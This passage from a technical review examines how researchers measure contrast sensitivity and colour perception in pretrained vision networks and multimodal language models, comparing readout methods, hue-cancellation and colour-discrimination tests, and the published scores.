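Li and colleagues could measure sensitivity from their autoencoders' output images, but most networks output something else, such as an object's name. To measure the contrast sensitivity of such a network, an experimenter has to add a readout that turns its internal activity into a judgement about whether a pattern is present. Three studies have tested pretrained networks, each with a different readout, and their results disagree. One found sensitivity curves much like the human ones, while another found little agreement for faint patterns. The third found that some curves resembled the human one in shape or in height, but no curve resembled it in both.

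### A classifier trained to compare contrast

In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) tested 240 networks pretrained on tasks ranging from noise removal to object recognition. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on the features from one layer to tell which of two natural images had the higher contrast. The training images included no gratings. In the test, only one of the two images contained a grating, and the classifier had to pick it, as an observer does in a forced-choice experiment.

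The luminance curves were band-pass and both colour curves were low-pass. Networks trained on low-level tasks, such as removing noise or reproducing an image, came closest to the human curves, but networks trained on edge detection or object recognition also produced human-like curves. Akbarinia and colleagues conclude that deep networks model the human CSF faithfully and that the demands of processing the natural world shape the curve.

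Human-like curves appeared in every architecture, but in the early layers of some networks and the middle or final layers of others. The team suggests that all levels of the visual system may contribute to the human curve. Having many layers to choose from could also explain part of this result. If each of six candidate layers has a one-in-four chance of a human-like curve by accident, 82% of networks will have at least one such layer. Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing the layer before they measure the curve.

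### What the classifier can add

A linear classifier simply multiplies each feature by a trained weight and adds up the results, but it can have many weights. ecosyste.ms' *DeepTHS*, a catalogue entry for a later version of the team's software, gives an example for an early layer of ResNet-50. Each image produces 64 maps of 56 by 56 numbers, so a pair of images produces 401,408 numbers. With one weight per number for each of the two answers, the classifier has about 800,000 weights. The example settings train it on 15,000 samples.

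With so many weights, the classifier can itself create large differences in measured sensitivity. Suppose a network has one feature for coarse patterns and one for fine patterns, and both rise by 1 unit per unit of contrast. The network itself is then equally sensitive to both. Because photographs contain more coarse contrast than fine, training might give the coarse feature a weight of 2 and the fine one a weight of 0.2. Suppose training also leaves the classifier with a slight bias of 0.01 towards the first image. When the grating is in the second image, its weighted response has to exceed 0.01 for a correct answer. A coarse grating reaches this threshold at a contrast of 0.005 and a fine one only at 0.05. The measured sensitivities are 200 and 20, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from the classifier.

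The leftover preference matters because an ordinary network always gives exactly the same response to the same image. It lacks the internal noise that hides faint patterns from people. Unless the experimenter adds noise, the network's threshold depends on small imperfections in the readout.

Two features of the study suggest that the classifier did not produce the whole curve. It was not trained on gratings, so it could not simply learn to detect each frequency as well as possible. The curves also varied with the network's original task and with the layer, although the classifier was always trained the same way. If the training procedure alone had determined the curves, they should have been similar across networks. The procedure could still have added a common component to all of them, such as a preference for coarse patterns.

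Applying the same classifier to an untrained copy of each network would help to measure that component. Raw pixels are a poor control because a linear classifier fails on them when the position of the stripes varies, whatever the network would have contributed. A grating and its negative, with the light and dark stripes swapped, have the same contrast, but a linear rule that adds to the score for one must subtract from the score for the other. Changing the classifier's training images would be another useful check. The example settings in ecosyste.ms' *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, the entry for the original software, already use binary shapes instead of natural images.

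### The angle between two responses

Cai and colleagues object that a classifier trained to compare contrast biases the result, and their own method involves no extra training. They give an encoder two images, usually one with a pattern and one without, and arrange the features for each image into a long vector. They then calculate the angle between the two vectors:

S = (1/π) arccos [ F_T · F_R / (|F_T| |F_R|) ]

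F_T is the vector for the test image and F_R the vector for the reference image. S is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

Using the angle still assumes that only changes in the direction of the feature vector count. Suppose a uniform image gives the features (10, 0), a coarse grating gives (10, 1) and a fine grating gives (12, 0). The coarse grating turns the vector by about 6 degrees, so S is 0.03. The fine grating makes the vector longer without turning it, so S is 0. The ordinary distance from the uniform image's vector is 1 for the coarse grating and 2 for the fine one, so by that measure the network is twice as sensitive to the fine grating as to the coarse one.

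Cai and colleagues tried several measures and kept the angle because it agreed best with the human data. That choice makes a resemblance more likely to appear, so the poor matches they found are more convincing and the good ones less so.

The study tested 43 encoders. Only 11 are mainly convolutional and the other 32 are transformers, so its general conclusions are mostly about transformers. The images were 224 pixels wide and were assumed to have 60 pixels per degree, which makes each one 3.7 degrees wide, about the size of a 4-centimetre photograph seen from 60 centimetres away. The study explains that two of the encoder families, DINO and DINOv2, were trained on 224-pixel images, and that 3.7 degrees roughly covers the fovea. But it also calls the figure of 60 arbitrary, and a different value would shift every encoder's curve along the frequency axis.

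Most image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On the background Cai and colleagues used, a grating with a contrast of 0.005, close to the lowest human threshold, changes those values by only about 0.3. Rounding would erase the grating, so the team let the encoders accept fractional values. The encoders had probably received very few such faint patterns during training, since their training photographs came from ordinary image files.

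### How to read the alignment score

For most of the tests, Cai and colleagues scored each encoder by how well its angles followed human thresholds. The thresholds for simple detection came from castleCSF, the formula by Ashraf and colleagues. At each of 20 frequencies, the team multiplied the human threshold contrast by ten factors between 0.5 and 2. The score was the rank correlation between these factors and the angles for the 200 resulting images. An encoder tuned like human vision should score 1, because a grating at twice the human threshold would give the same angle at every frequency, and a larger angle than any grating at threshold.

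A score near 0.5 may reflect no human-like frequency tuning at all. In a simplified case, two gratings have human thresholds of 0.005 and 0.05, and each is shown at half, one and two times its threshold. A system that responds only to physical contrast, with no preference for any frequency, ranks all three images of the second grating above all three of the first. It still scores 0.48, because the angle rises with contrast for each grating separately.

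Cai and colleagues included this kind of baseline by applying the angle to raw pixels, without an encoder. It scored 0.47 on luminance gratings. Only nine of the 43 encoders scored higher, all of them transformers. The table compares raw pixels with three encoders and with ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure built on models of human vision. Higher values are better except in the last column, which gives an error.

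| | Luminance gratings | Red-green gratings | Yellow-violet gratings | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise | Contrast-matching error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 encoder (convolutional) | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| DINOv2, large version with registers (transformer) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
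| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

Even the baseline, ColorVideoVDP, scored only 0.55 for luminance gratings, so an encoder's distance from 1 means little unless it is compared with the baseline's. The score depends only on the order of the angles, so it cannot be used to tell whether an encoder is as sensitive as a person. To compare sensitivity, Cai and colleagues plotted the angles for one encoder from each of several families. None followed the human curve. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder were broadly band-pass for luminance, but the Stable Diffusion encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. The colour responses were irregular and, unlike human ones, were not shifted towards low frequencies.

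This contradicts Akbarinia and colleagues' low-pass colour curves, though one result in the table partly agrees with them. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 encoder had the highest red-green score of all, and it belongs to an autoencoder, the type of network that Akbarinia and colleagues found to be among the closest to human vision. But the encoder of a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, scored only 0.38, so training an autoencoder doesn't reliably produce the resemblance.

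Two further detection tests varied the size and the brightness of the pattern. People detect larger patches more easily, and most encoders responded more strongly to them. This response doesn't require learning, because a larger patch changes more pixels, and raw pixels alone scored 0.90. As the background became darker, all the plotted encoders lost sensitivity faster than people do. Cai and colleagues suggest that this may come from the standard image format and from training photographs that contain little information in dark areas.

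### Masking and contrast constancy

In contrast masking, one pattern makes another harder to see. For example, a faint grating is harder to see on top of a strong one of similar fineness and orientation. A very faint background pattern, or mask, has little effect on the threshold, which is the lowest contrast at which the test pattern can be detected. A barely visible mask whose stripes line up with those of the test pattern can even lower the threshold. Above that level, the threshold rises with the contrast of the mask.

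Masking can arise in any system whose response levels off as contrast rises. Suppose the response to contrast c is c/(c + 0.1). Adding a contrast of 0.05 to a blank background raises the response from 0 to 0.33. Adding the same amount to a mask of contrast 0.4 raises the response only from 0.80 to 0.82, so the addition is much harder to detect. Raw pixels have almost no masking of this kind, because the added grating changes the pixel values by nearly the same amount with or without a mask.

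DINOv2's high masking scores are therefore more informative than its other scores. One version scored 0.95 with a grating as the mask, compared with 0.51 for raw pixels. None of the 11 convolutional encoders scored above 0.54 on that test, although a few did well when the mask was noise. Even a high score does not identify the mechanism, because many operations can make a response level off.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the encoders matched people better on masking than on detection because overlapping patterns are common in photographs, while faint patterns on a uniform background are rare. This cannot be the full explanation, because two OpenCLIP encoders with the same design (ViT-B/32) but different training images scored 0.40 and 0.88 with a grating as the mask. Both sets of images presumably contained plenty of overlapping patterns. The team says its approach reveals correlations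 and cannot identify causes.

Cai and colleagues adapted Georgeson and Sullivan's experiment to test contrast constancy, the tendency of clearly visible gratings of different frequencies to look equally strong when their physical contrast is equal. They used a reference grating of 5 cycles per degree at eight contrasts, from 0.005 to 0.629. For each contrast, they found how much contrast a grating of another frequency needed for the network's response to it to make the same angle with the response to a uniform field. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly reproduced the human matches, except below 1 cycle per degree, where their responses were too weak.

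But only one of the 43 encoders had a smaller matching error than raw pixels. Gratings with equal physical contrast change pixel values by equal amounts at every frequency, so raw pixels have contrast constancy automatically. Contrast constancy is surprising in people because their thresholds differ so much between frequencies, and the visual system seems to compensate for this once patterns are clearly visible. An encoder that receives sharp pixels has no lens blur to compensate for, so if it matches contrasts as people do, it may just have preserved a property of its input.

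The masking and matching tests used only luminance patterns. Colour may behave differently well above threshold. Wuerger and colleagues describe a proposal that single-opponent cells detect faint colour patterns, while double-opponent cells, which respond to edges, determine the appearance of colours well above threshold. If so, a network could match human colour thresholds and still differ from people on the stronger colours that make up most photographs.

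Cai and colleagues also found that encoders with better masking or matching scores tended to be more accurate on standard vision tasks, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.8 in absolute value. The highest correlations come from pooling DINO with its successor DINOv2, so they may mostly reflect differences between the two generations.

### Asking the model in words

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, criticise both earlier readouts. In their view, a classifier mixes the network's perception with the classifier's own performance, and a distance between features imposes a measure that may be unnatural for the network. They instead asked eight multimodal language models, which accept images and text and answer in words, questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?"

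The images contained random noise, filtered to keep only a narrow range of spatial frequencies. The team assumed that each image was 4 degrees wide and used 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8. All the patterns varied only in luminance, so the study offers no evidence about colour. For every frequency and every wording of the question, they plotted the share of "yes" answers against contrast and fitted a Weibull function, a standard S-shaped curve:

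P(c) = 1 − exp[ −(c/α)^β ]

P(c) is the probability of a "yes" at contrast c. The parameter α is the contrast at which P reaches 63%, and β determines how steeply the curve rises. The threshold, the contrast at which P is 50%, is α(ln 2)^(1/β). If α is 0.1 and β is 2, the threshold is 0.083 and the sensitivity is 12.

The formula assumes that a model never answers "yes" to a blank image, since P(0) is 0, so it doesn't fit a model that does so 30% of the time. The answers also depend on how much evidence a model needs before it answers "yes", as they do with people. Suppose two models have the same internal evidence of a pattern, and this evidence grows in proportion to contrast. If one model needs twice as much evidence as the other, its sensitivity will be half as high at every frequency, but its curve will have the same shape. Asking which of two images contains a pattern would largely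 avoid this problem.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared shape and height with a standard human curve. They used correlation for shape, and root-mean-square error for the overall difference in sensitivity. These are four of the eight models:

| Model | Correlation with the human curve | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion | 0.84 | 131.6 |
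| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The model with the best correlation is tied for the largest error, and the model with the smallest error has a mediocre correlation. For example, suppose human sensitivity is 50, 200 and 100 at three frequencies. A model with sensitivities of 0.5, 2 and 1 correlates perfectly with the human curve but has an error of 131, almost as large as the 132 of a model that never detects anything. A model with sensitivities of 60, 100 and 110 has a correlation of only 0.62, but its error is 58.

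Four of the eight models had errors between 130.6 and 131.6. Their sensitivity was probably so low that the error is essentially just the height of the human curve. If so, the model with the correlation of 0.86 has a curve that rises and falls in roughly the right places but lies far below the human one. The two Qwen models also show that a good correlation need not carry over to a larger model from the same family. In the journal version of the study, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues still conclude that some models match the human curve in shape or scale, but none in both.

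The wording of the question also changed the answers. The team used 25 versions, replacing "pattern" with words such as "structure" or "arrangement", adding adjectives such as "visible", or changing the word order. The InternVL2.5 models were the most affected, and LLaVA-1.5 was among the most consistent.

The replacements for "pattern" included "design", "motif" and "noise", which differ in meaning. The test images were noise, and few people would call them a motif, so some of the variation may come from understanding the words rather than from unstable vision. Consistency does not prove good vision either, because a model that always answered "no" would be perfectly consistent.

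There is some evidence that the curves capture how the models use images. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested how well two InternVL3 models with band-pass curves classified photographs after one range of frequencies was removed or had noise added to it. They kept the overall change in pixel values the same for each range. Accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the models had been most sensitive to the test patterns. This is a useful check because the photographs were not used to measure the curves, although the team reports it for only two models.

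The team also adapted the method to CLIP and SigLIP2, which cannot answer questions but can measure how well a caption fits an image. They counted the better-fitting of two captions, such as "a flat image" and "an image with a pattern", as the model's answer. Both models had much flatter and higher curves than the language models. Cai and colleagues tested encoders from the CLIP family using the angle, and the one they plotted responded very inconsistently across frequencies. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP, but their results suggest how much a curve can depend on the readout.

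### Where to read a network, and how

Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* that when a complicated readout finds human-like sensitivity in a network, the sensitivity may come from the readout. The retina, for example, already contains the information needed for later visual judgements, and a sufficiently complicated readout could extract it, but that would not make the retina a good model of the rest of the visual system. They recommend the simplest possible readout, and their supplement compares six readouts at every layer of three networks.

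A defender of trained classifiers could reply that experience also shapes how later stages of the brain interpret the activity of earlier ones, and that the brain doesn't compare raw responses by distance or angle. A fixed distance treats every feature as equally relevant, which is also an assumption. Verbal answers avoid choices by the experimenter, but they make the language part of the model the readout, and its developers trained that part mostly for other purposes. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues deal with this by averaging over many wordings and reporting how much the answers vary. Their method is probably the best way to find out what the whole system will do, though it is less suitable for finding out what its image encoder can detect.

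Vila-Tomás and colleagues also argue that one curve is too little to establish a resemblance. They propose ten properties of early human vision, with test images for each. Besides the luminance and colour CSFs, the list covers sensitivity to different wavelengths, the shapes of receptive fields, the way responses level off as brightness, colour or contrast increases, and masking by patterns of different strength, frequency and orientation. They compared three networks, using the distance between responses as the readout:

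| Network | How it got its parameters | Luminance CSF | Colour CSFs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMultiLayer | From vision science and human judgements | Band-pass | Low-pass | 0.68 |
| PerceptNet | Training to predict human ratings of image distortions | Band-pass | Band-pass, with yellow-blue too high | 0.26 |
| Bio-U-Net | Training to outline objects | Rises with frequency | Too high at middle frequencies | 0.20 |

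The average score combines correlations for all the properties, on a scale from −1 to 1. The first network scored significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The team acknowledges that it succeeded partly because its design includes human-like colour channels and receptive fields. The CSFs were not built in directly, so they are a somewhat better test.

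A single curve can mislead because a network can match people on contrast detection without matching them on masking, or the reverse. PerceptNet's luminance CSF was band-pass with a human-like shape, but a mask strengthened its response to a coarse pattern when it should have weakened it. DINOv2 does well on masking but poorly on detection.

The results also depended on the layer tested. In BioMultiLayer, sensitivity to different wavelengths was human-like in the first layer but not in the last. The response to brightness was more human-like in the last layer, so no single layer was suitable for testing both.

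It is still unclear why Akbarinia and colleagues found human-like curves and Cai and colleagues did not, because the two teams used different sets of networks, patterns, readouts and standards for a match. Cai and colleagues' second objection, that earlier studies treated the CSF as a description of clearly visible patterns, is weaker here because Akbarinia and colleagues measured thresholds. It applies mainly to Akbarinia and colleagues' assumption that a classifier trained on the visible contrast of photographs will also suit faint gratings. Isolating the effect of the readout would require applying all the methods to the same networks and images, with untrained networks included as a control.

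### Training a network to detect patterns

One can also train the whole network to detect gratings, without a separate readout. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, did this with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They simulated a simple camera that captured about 300 photons per pixel, with realistic random variation. The network started from random weights and learned to tell whether a particular pattern was present. They retrained it for every pattern and every contrast, each time on 300,000 simulated images.

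They compared the network with an ideal observer that knew the pattern exactly. They used a d′ of 1.5 as the criterion, where d′ measures how well an observer separates two cases, regardless of how cautious the observer is. An observer who correctly reports 77% of the patterns and wrongly reports one in 23% of the blank images reaches this level. For gratings, the network's sensitivity was on average 2.86% below the ideal. The sensitivity of a linear classifier trained on the pixels was 63% below the ideal.

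The sensitivity curve of a network this close to the ideal reflects the properties of the camera. Photon noise is about equally strong at all frequencies, so the ideal observer loses sensitivity only to fine patterns, which the lens blurs. It does not show the human loss of sensitivity at low frequencies. The human difference between colour and luminance would probably disappear as well. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* applies an ideal observer to simulated cone responses and finds nearly identical curves for luminance and red-green patterns of equal cone contrast. Training a network to detect gratings as well as possible would therefore remove the features researchers want to compare with human vision. This supports Akbarinia and colleagues' decision to leave the networks unchanged and to keep gratings out of the classifier's training.

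Reith and Wandell also found patterns that the network could not learn to detect well. They took a grating with one cycle per image and rearranged its pixels at random. This did not affect the ideal observer, which compares each pixel with its expected value, so the arrangement makes no difference. ResNet-18's sensitivity was 70% below the ideal observer's and 20% below the linear classifier's. It was also about 60% below the ideal for irregular computer-generated textures, but only 6% below for faces. The only photographs used to train the network were the faces it had to detect, so its difficulty with irregular patterns probably comes from its design. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters everywhere, which suits smooth or repeating patterns. Some of the preferences found in pretrained networks may likewise come from convolution rather than from the statistics of natural images.

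## Colour cancellation and colour discrimination tests

Researchers can also compare colour vision in people and networks using uniform patches of colour. One classic test is hue cancellation, which the psychologists Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich developed in the 1950s. An observer looks at a light of a single wavelength, such as an orange one, and adds green light until it no longer looks reddish. The mixture then looks yellowish, and the observer can cancel the yellow by adding blue light. The amounts of green and blue measure how reddish and how yellowish the original light was. Repeating this across the spectrum gives two curves, called valence functions, one for red-green and one for yellow-blue.

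Jameson and Hurvich took these curves to measure opponent coding in the visual system, an idea that goes back to Ewald Hering. Their experiment helped make it central to vision science. If the curves do measure opponent coding, a network that produces the same curves should also contain opponent signals, like the colour-opponent filters that some trained networks develop.

### A network that does nothing

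Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, show that this inference fails. They ran the test on artificial networks and found human-like curves, which surprised them because nobody had built opponent coding into the networks or trained them for it. Either training had led the networks to a human-like solution, or the experiment itself produced the curves. To find out which, they then tested an identity network, which outputs the same three numbers it receives.

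In the simulation, a program mixed the test light with four cancelling lights and adjusted their amounts until the network's response to the mixture was as close as possible to its response to grey. A negative amount means the program added the light to the grey instead. The cancelling lights had the wavelengths that Hurvich used as an observer: 475 nanometres (blue), 500 (green), 580 (yellow) and 700 (red). A fixed rule combined the four amounts into two curves. The team repeated the test with three input formats: ordinary digital red, green and blue, the responses of the L, M and S cones, and a format that already had opponent signals. All three produced curves very similar in shape to the human ones, but the team had scaled their height to fit the human data.

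A simplified example shows why the format makes so little difference. Suppose a light looks grey when its L, M and S responses are equal, and an orange light produces responses of (4, 2, 1). One unit of green light produces (1, 3, 1), and one unit of blue light produces (0, 0, 1). Adding one unit of green and three of blue to the orange light gives (5, 5, 5), which is grey.

A second observer recodes the cone responses as brightness (L + M), red-green (L − M) and yellow-blue (L + M − 2S). For this observer the orange light is (6, 2, 4), a unit of green is (4, −2, 2) and a unit of blue is (0, 0, −2). Adding one unit of green and three of blue to the orange gives (10, 0, 0), which is grey again. Both observers therefore need the same amounts of green and blue light to cancel the orange, even though they code colour differently.

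Two lights that produce identical cone responses still match however the brain or network recodes those responses. A recoding that keeps different colours distinct also creates no new exact matches. The amounts of cancelling light needed therefore depend on the receptors and which lights are used, not on the recoding. Nonlinear formats such as digital RGB can alter the result when the program finds only an approximate match, but this made little difference in the simulations.

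The opponent shape of the cancellation curve comes from the choice of lights. Measuring a colour by the amount of blue or yellow light needed to cancel it places the colour on a blue-yellow axis with grey at zero, so the curve must be positive on one side of grey and negative on the other. A different pair of complementary lights (two lights that mix to grey) would define a different axis and give a different curve.

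The preprint *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* tested this by moving the cancelling lights across the spectrum. Each choice of lights required 50 matches, one for each test wavelength. The error relative to the human curves was smallest at or very near the classical lights and grew with other choices. This held for all three input formats.

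None of this refutes opponent coding in people. The team points out that recordings from opponent cells and statistical arguments about efficient coding are much stronger evidence for it. One could object that the simulation leaves out the most interesting part of the human task, which is judging that a light has stopped looking reddish while it still looks yellow. The identity network has no separate measure of redness, so the program has to give it a grey target. The team considers this a minor difference, because a person could go on to cancel the yellow as well. That seems right for the shape of the curves, but the human ability to judge redness separately still needs an explanation, and opponent coding is a good candidate.

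Human-like cancellation curves are not evidence that a network codes colour as humans do. A match is evidence only if a non-human system could have failed the test, but any system that receives three suitable colour signals and keeps them distinct will pass when the test uses the classical lights.

### Colours that people cannot tell apart

Colour discrimination tests are harder to pass by accident, because they measure how far a colour can change before an observer notices. In 1942 David MacAdam measured this for 25 colours of equal luminance. On a standard colour diagram, the colours his observer confused with each of these formed an ellipse. The ellipses differed greatly in size and direction, so equal distances on the diagram were not equally visible.

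Neural noise is a common explanation for the limits of human colour discrimination. According to *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance* (2016), people can distinguish two colours when the average neural responses to them differ by more than the responses vary from trial to trial. Ordinary networks lack this noise, so researchers can only test which colours a network represents as more or less similar.

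MacAdam's data came from a single observer. Later datasets are broader, and *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) uses several of them, including 17 ellipses from 16 observers who compared printed samples. Measuring every region of colour space directly would take too many trials, so Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) combined measurements with a statistical model in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*.

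For practical work, the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) has condensed such data into colour spaces and formulas. Its CIELAB space describes a colour by its lightness L\*, its position between green and red (a\*) and its position between blue and yellow (b\*). Chroma, C, is the distance from grey, and hue is the direction. Distances in CIELAB correspond only roughly to visible differences, so the current standard formula, CIEDE2000, corrects them. For two similar colours of equal lightness, and leaving out special corrections for greys and blues, the formula is

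ΔE = √[ (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² ]

Here ΔC is the difference in chroma and ΔH is the difference in hue, both in CIELAB units. The scale factors are S_C = 1 + 0.045 C and S_H = 1 + 0.015 C T, where T depends on the hue and is often close to 1. At a chroma of 60, S_C is 3.7 and S_H is about 1.9. A change in chroma must therefore be about twice as large as a change in hue to be equally visible, and the region of indistinguishable colours is an ellipse about twice as long as it is wide.

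### Fifty encoders and a score below chance

*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) compared about 50 pretrained encoders with ellipses calculated from CIEDE2000. The researchers chose 18 reference colours and four levels of chroma, from 5 to 80. They drew a circle around each reference, with a radius twice the ellipse's longer half-axis, and sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 between the ellipse and the circle.

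Each encoder received every colour as a uniform patch. The team compared its features with those for the reference colour by cosine similarity, which is based on the same angle that Cai and colleagues used for contrast. They then selected the 250 colours that the encoder represented as most similar to the reference. If G is the set of 250 colours inside the human ellipse and P the encoder's set, the score is intersection over union:

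IoU = (number of colours in both G and P) / (number of colours in G or P)

The best encoder, AIM-v2, averaged about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. Ehab and colleagues conclude that human-like colour discrimination does not emerge from current training methods.

The study gives no chance level, but it can be calculated from the procedure. If an encoder picks 250 of the 500 colours at random, on average 125 of them will fall inside the ellipse. The chosen colours and those inside the ellipse then cover 250 + 250 − 125 = 375 colours between them, so the score is 125/375, or one third. For a single reference colour, random variation would move the score by only about 0.02 in either direction. An average of 0.22 corresponds to about 90 correct colours out of 250, well below the 125 expected from random selection.

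Other simple rules would do much better than chance. The table assumes an ellipse twice as long as it is wide and the sampling described in the study.

| Rule for picking 250 colours | Colours inside the ellipse | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best encoder, as reported | about 90 | 0.22 |
| Random choice | 125 | 0.33 |
| Distance along the ellipse's long axis only | about 172 | 0.52 |
| Plain distance in a\* and b\* | about 231 | 0.86 |
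| CIEDE2000 | 250 | 1 |

The third rule ignores changes along the short axis, the direction in which people are most sensitive, and still scores 0.52. To score 0.22, an encoder would have to represent many colours near the reference as less similar to it than colours further away. That would be strange for a system that responds smoothly to colour. It also doesn't fit the team's own maps, in which the similarity regions of encoders such as DINOv2 often followed the direction of the human ellipses.

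The sampling or the scoring may therefore have differed from the description. If the 500 colours were spread evenly over the circle, only about an eighth of them would lie inside such an ellipse. The chance score would then be about 0.07, and the best encoder would beat it, although plain distance would still score about 0.64. If the program instead selected the least similar colours by mistake, we would expect scores below one third, and the ranking of encoders would be reversed. The paper does not give enough detail to decide between these possibilities.

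The low scores therefore do not establish whether the encoders have human-like discrimination. Scoring random selections and plain RGB distance with the same program would probably reveal the problem.

The comparisons between encoders depend on the same calculation. Ehab and colleagues report that self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, generally scored higher than supervised ones, but their list has only six self-supervised encoders and 40 supervised ones. AIM-v2 belongs to a third group, trained with language. Ehab and colleagues also report that VGG16, an older convolutional network, was competitive with much larger and newer models. If the ranking holds up, making an encoder larger does not by itself bring it closer to human colour discrimination.

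Even a corrected score would not measure thresholds. The program always selects 250 colours, so the test covers the shape and direction of the ellipses but not their size.

*The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI*, a conference abstract, reports a more favourable result with a different readout. Its linear classifiers, trained on the features of several networks, had thresholds with a human-like difference between hue and chroma. The networks had learned tasks such as recognising objects and matching images with text. As with the contrast classifiers, this result needs a control, such as the same readout applied to raw pixel values.

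### The arrangement of colours as a whole

Discrimination ellipses describe very small colour differences. A network could get the ellipses wrong and still place orange between red and yellow, with blue far away. It could also have accurate ellipses around every colour but arrange the colours wrongly over larger distances. Researchers therefore test the overall arrangement separately, usually by asking people how similar pairs of clearly different colours look.

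As Ehab and colleagues report, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours. Only CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, matched the human arrangement at a fine-grained level.

Oizumi and his collaborators had already used a demanding test for such matches, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. It tries to match two sets of colours using only the distances within each set, without labels. Suppose people judge red and orange to be 1 unit apart, orange and blue 4, and red and blue 5. A network has three unlabelled colours, with A and B 5 units apart, B and C 1, and A and C 4. The only assignment that preserves all the distances is A = blue, B = red and C = orange. With more colours and imperfect data, the method searches for the assignment Γ that minimises

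Σ [ D(i, j) − D′(k, l) ]² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l)

D holds the distances in one set and D′ those in the other, and Γ(i, k) is the share of colour i that the method assigns to colour k. The sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l. The result is fine-grained if the method assigns most colours to their true counterparts. This criterion is stricter than a correlation between the two sets of distances, because that correlation can be high even if the method confuses neighbouring colours.

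The test can also find a mismatch. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, aligned judgements of 93 colours between groups of people with typical colour vision without using labels. Their results suggest that the arrangement of colours differs between people with typical colour vision and colour-blind people.

Language may partly explain CLIP's success. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, found correspondences between the colour similarities of people and of large language models, which learn mostly from text. Captions could therefore teach a network something about how people arrange colours. Akbarinia, in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, found that networks trained only on images predicted about 80% of human data on colour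 categories, and that networks trained on both images and text accounted for the rest. Any resemblance that comes from words is not evidence that a network processes colour signals as the eye and visual cortex do.

The effect of CLIP training may also depend on the network's design. Xu (2025), in *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, compared more than 30 models with brain scans of 20 people who viewed nine colours. CLIP training raised the correlation with the brain data by 0.058 for a transformer and lowered it by 0.047 for a convolutional network. But the average correlation across models was only 0.020 when people looked at the colours and −0.010 when they also judged them. Nine colours give 36 pairs, so differences this small are weak evidence that CLIP training affects the two designs differently.

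### Comparing networks with a simpler model

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, showed 100 people two pairs of colours at a time and asked which pair's colours were more similar. They then used the features of three networks to make the same choice. They also included the kind of baseline that Ehab and colleagues left out, a model built from wavelets, which are fixed filters that respond to patterns of different sizes and directions and need no training on photographs.

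| Basis for the choice | Agreement with most people |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained to classify images | 46.5% |
| ResNet trained to classify images | 56.5% |
| Convolutional network trained to transfer artistic styles | 66% |
| Wavelets applied to red, green and blue | 69% |
| Wavelets applied to a perceptually uniform colour space | 71% |
| Distance in that colour space, without wavelets | 73% |

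Random guessing would give 50%. The colour space in the last two rows is designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people, which gives those rows an advantage. The version with ordinary red, green and blue lacks this advantage but was still more accurate than the two image classifiers. On a uniform patch, wavelet filters respond to little besides the average colour, so the wavelet model probably succeeded largely by comparing average colours. The classifiers received the same colours but had lost or distorted some of that information by their late layers.

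The exact percentages do not measure the networks' general accuracy, because the team chose 140 of the 200 colour pairs for how strongly the wavelet model and ResNet disagreed about them. In comparisons made up entirely of such pairs, ResNet agreed with people 40.6% of the time and the wavelet model 66.6%. In the remaining comparisons, the figures were 71.1% and 76.9%. Selecting disagreements works well for finding which of two models is closer to people, but it makes the weaker one look worse than it would on random pairs.

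The style-transfer network's higher score suggests that the training task matters, since copying a painting's style requires sensitivity to colour. But the network also differed from ResNet in design. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to train networks of different designs on the same task.

### Two networks, one task and different colour spaces

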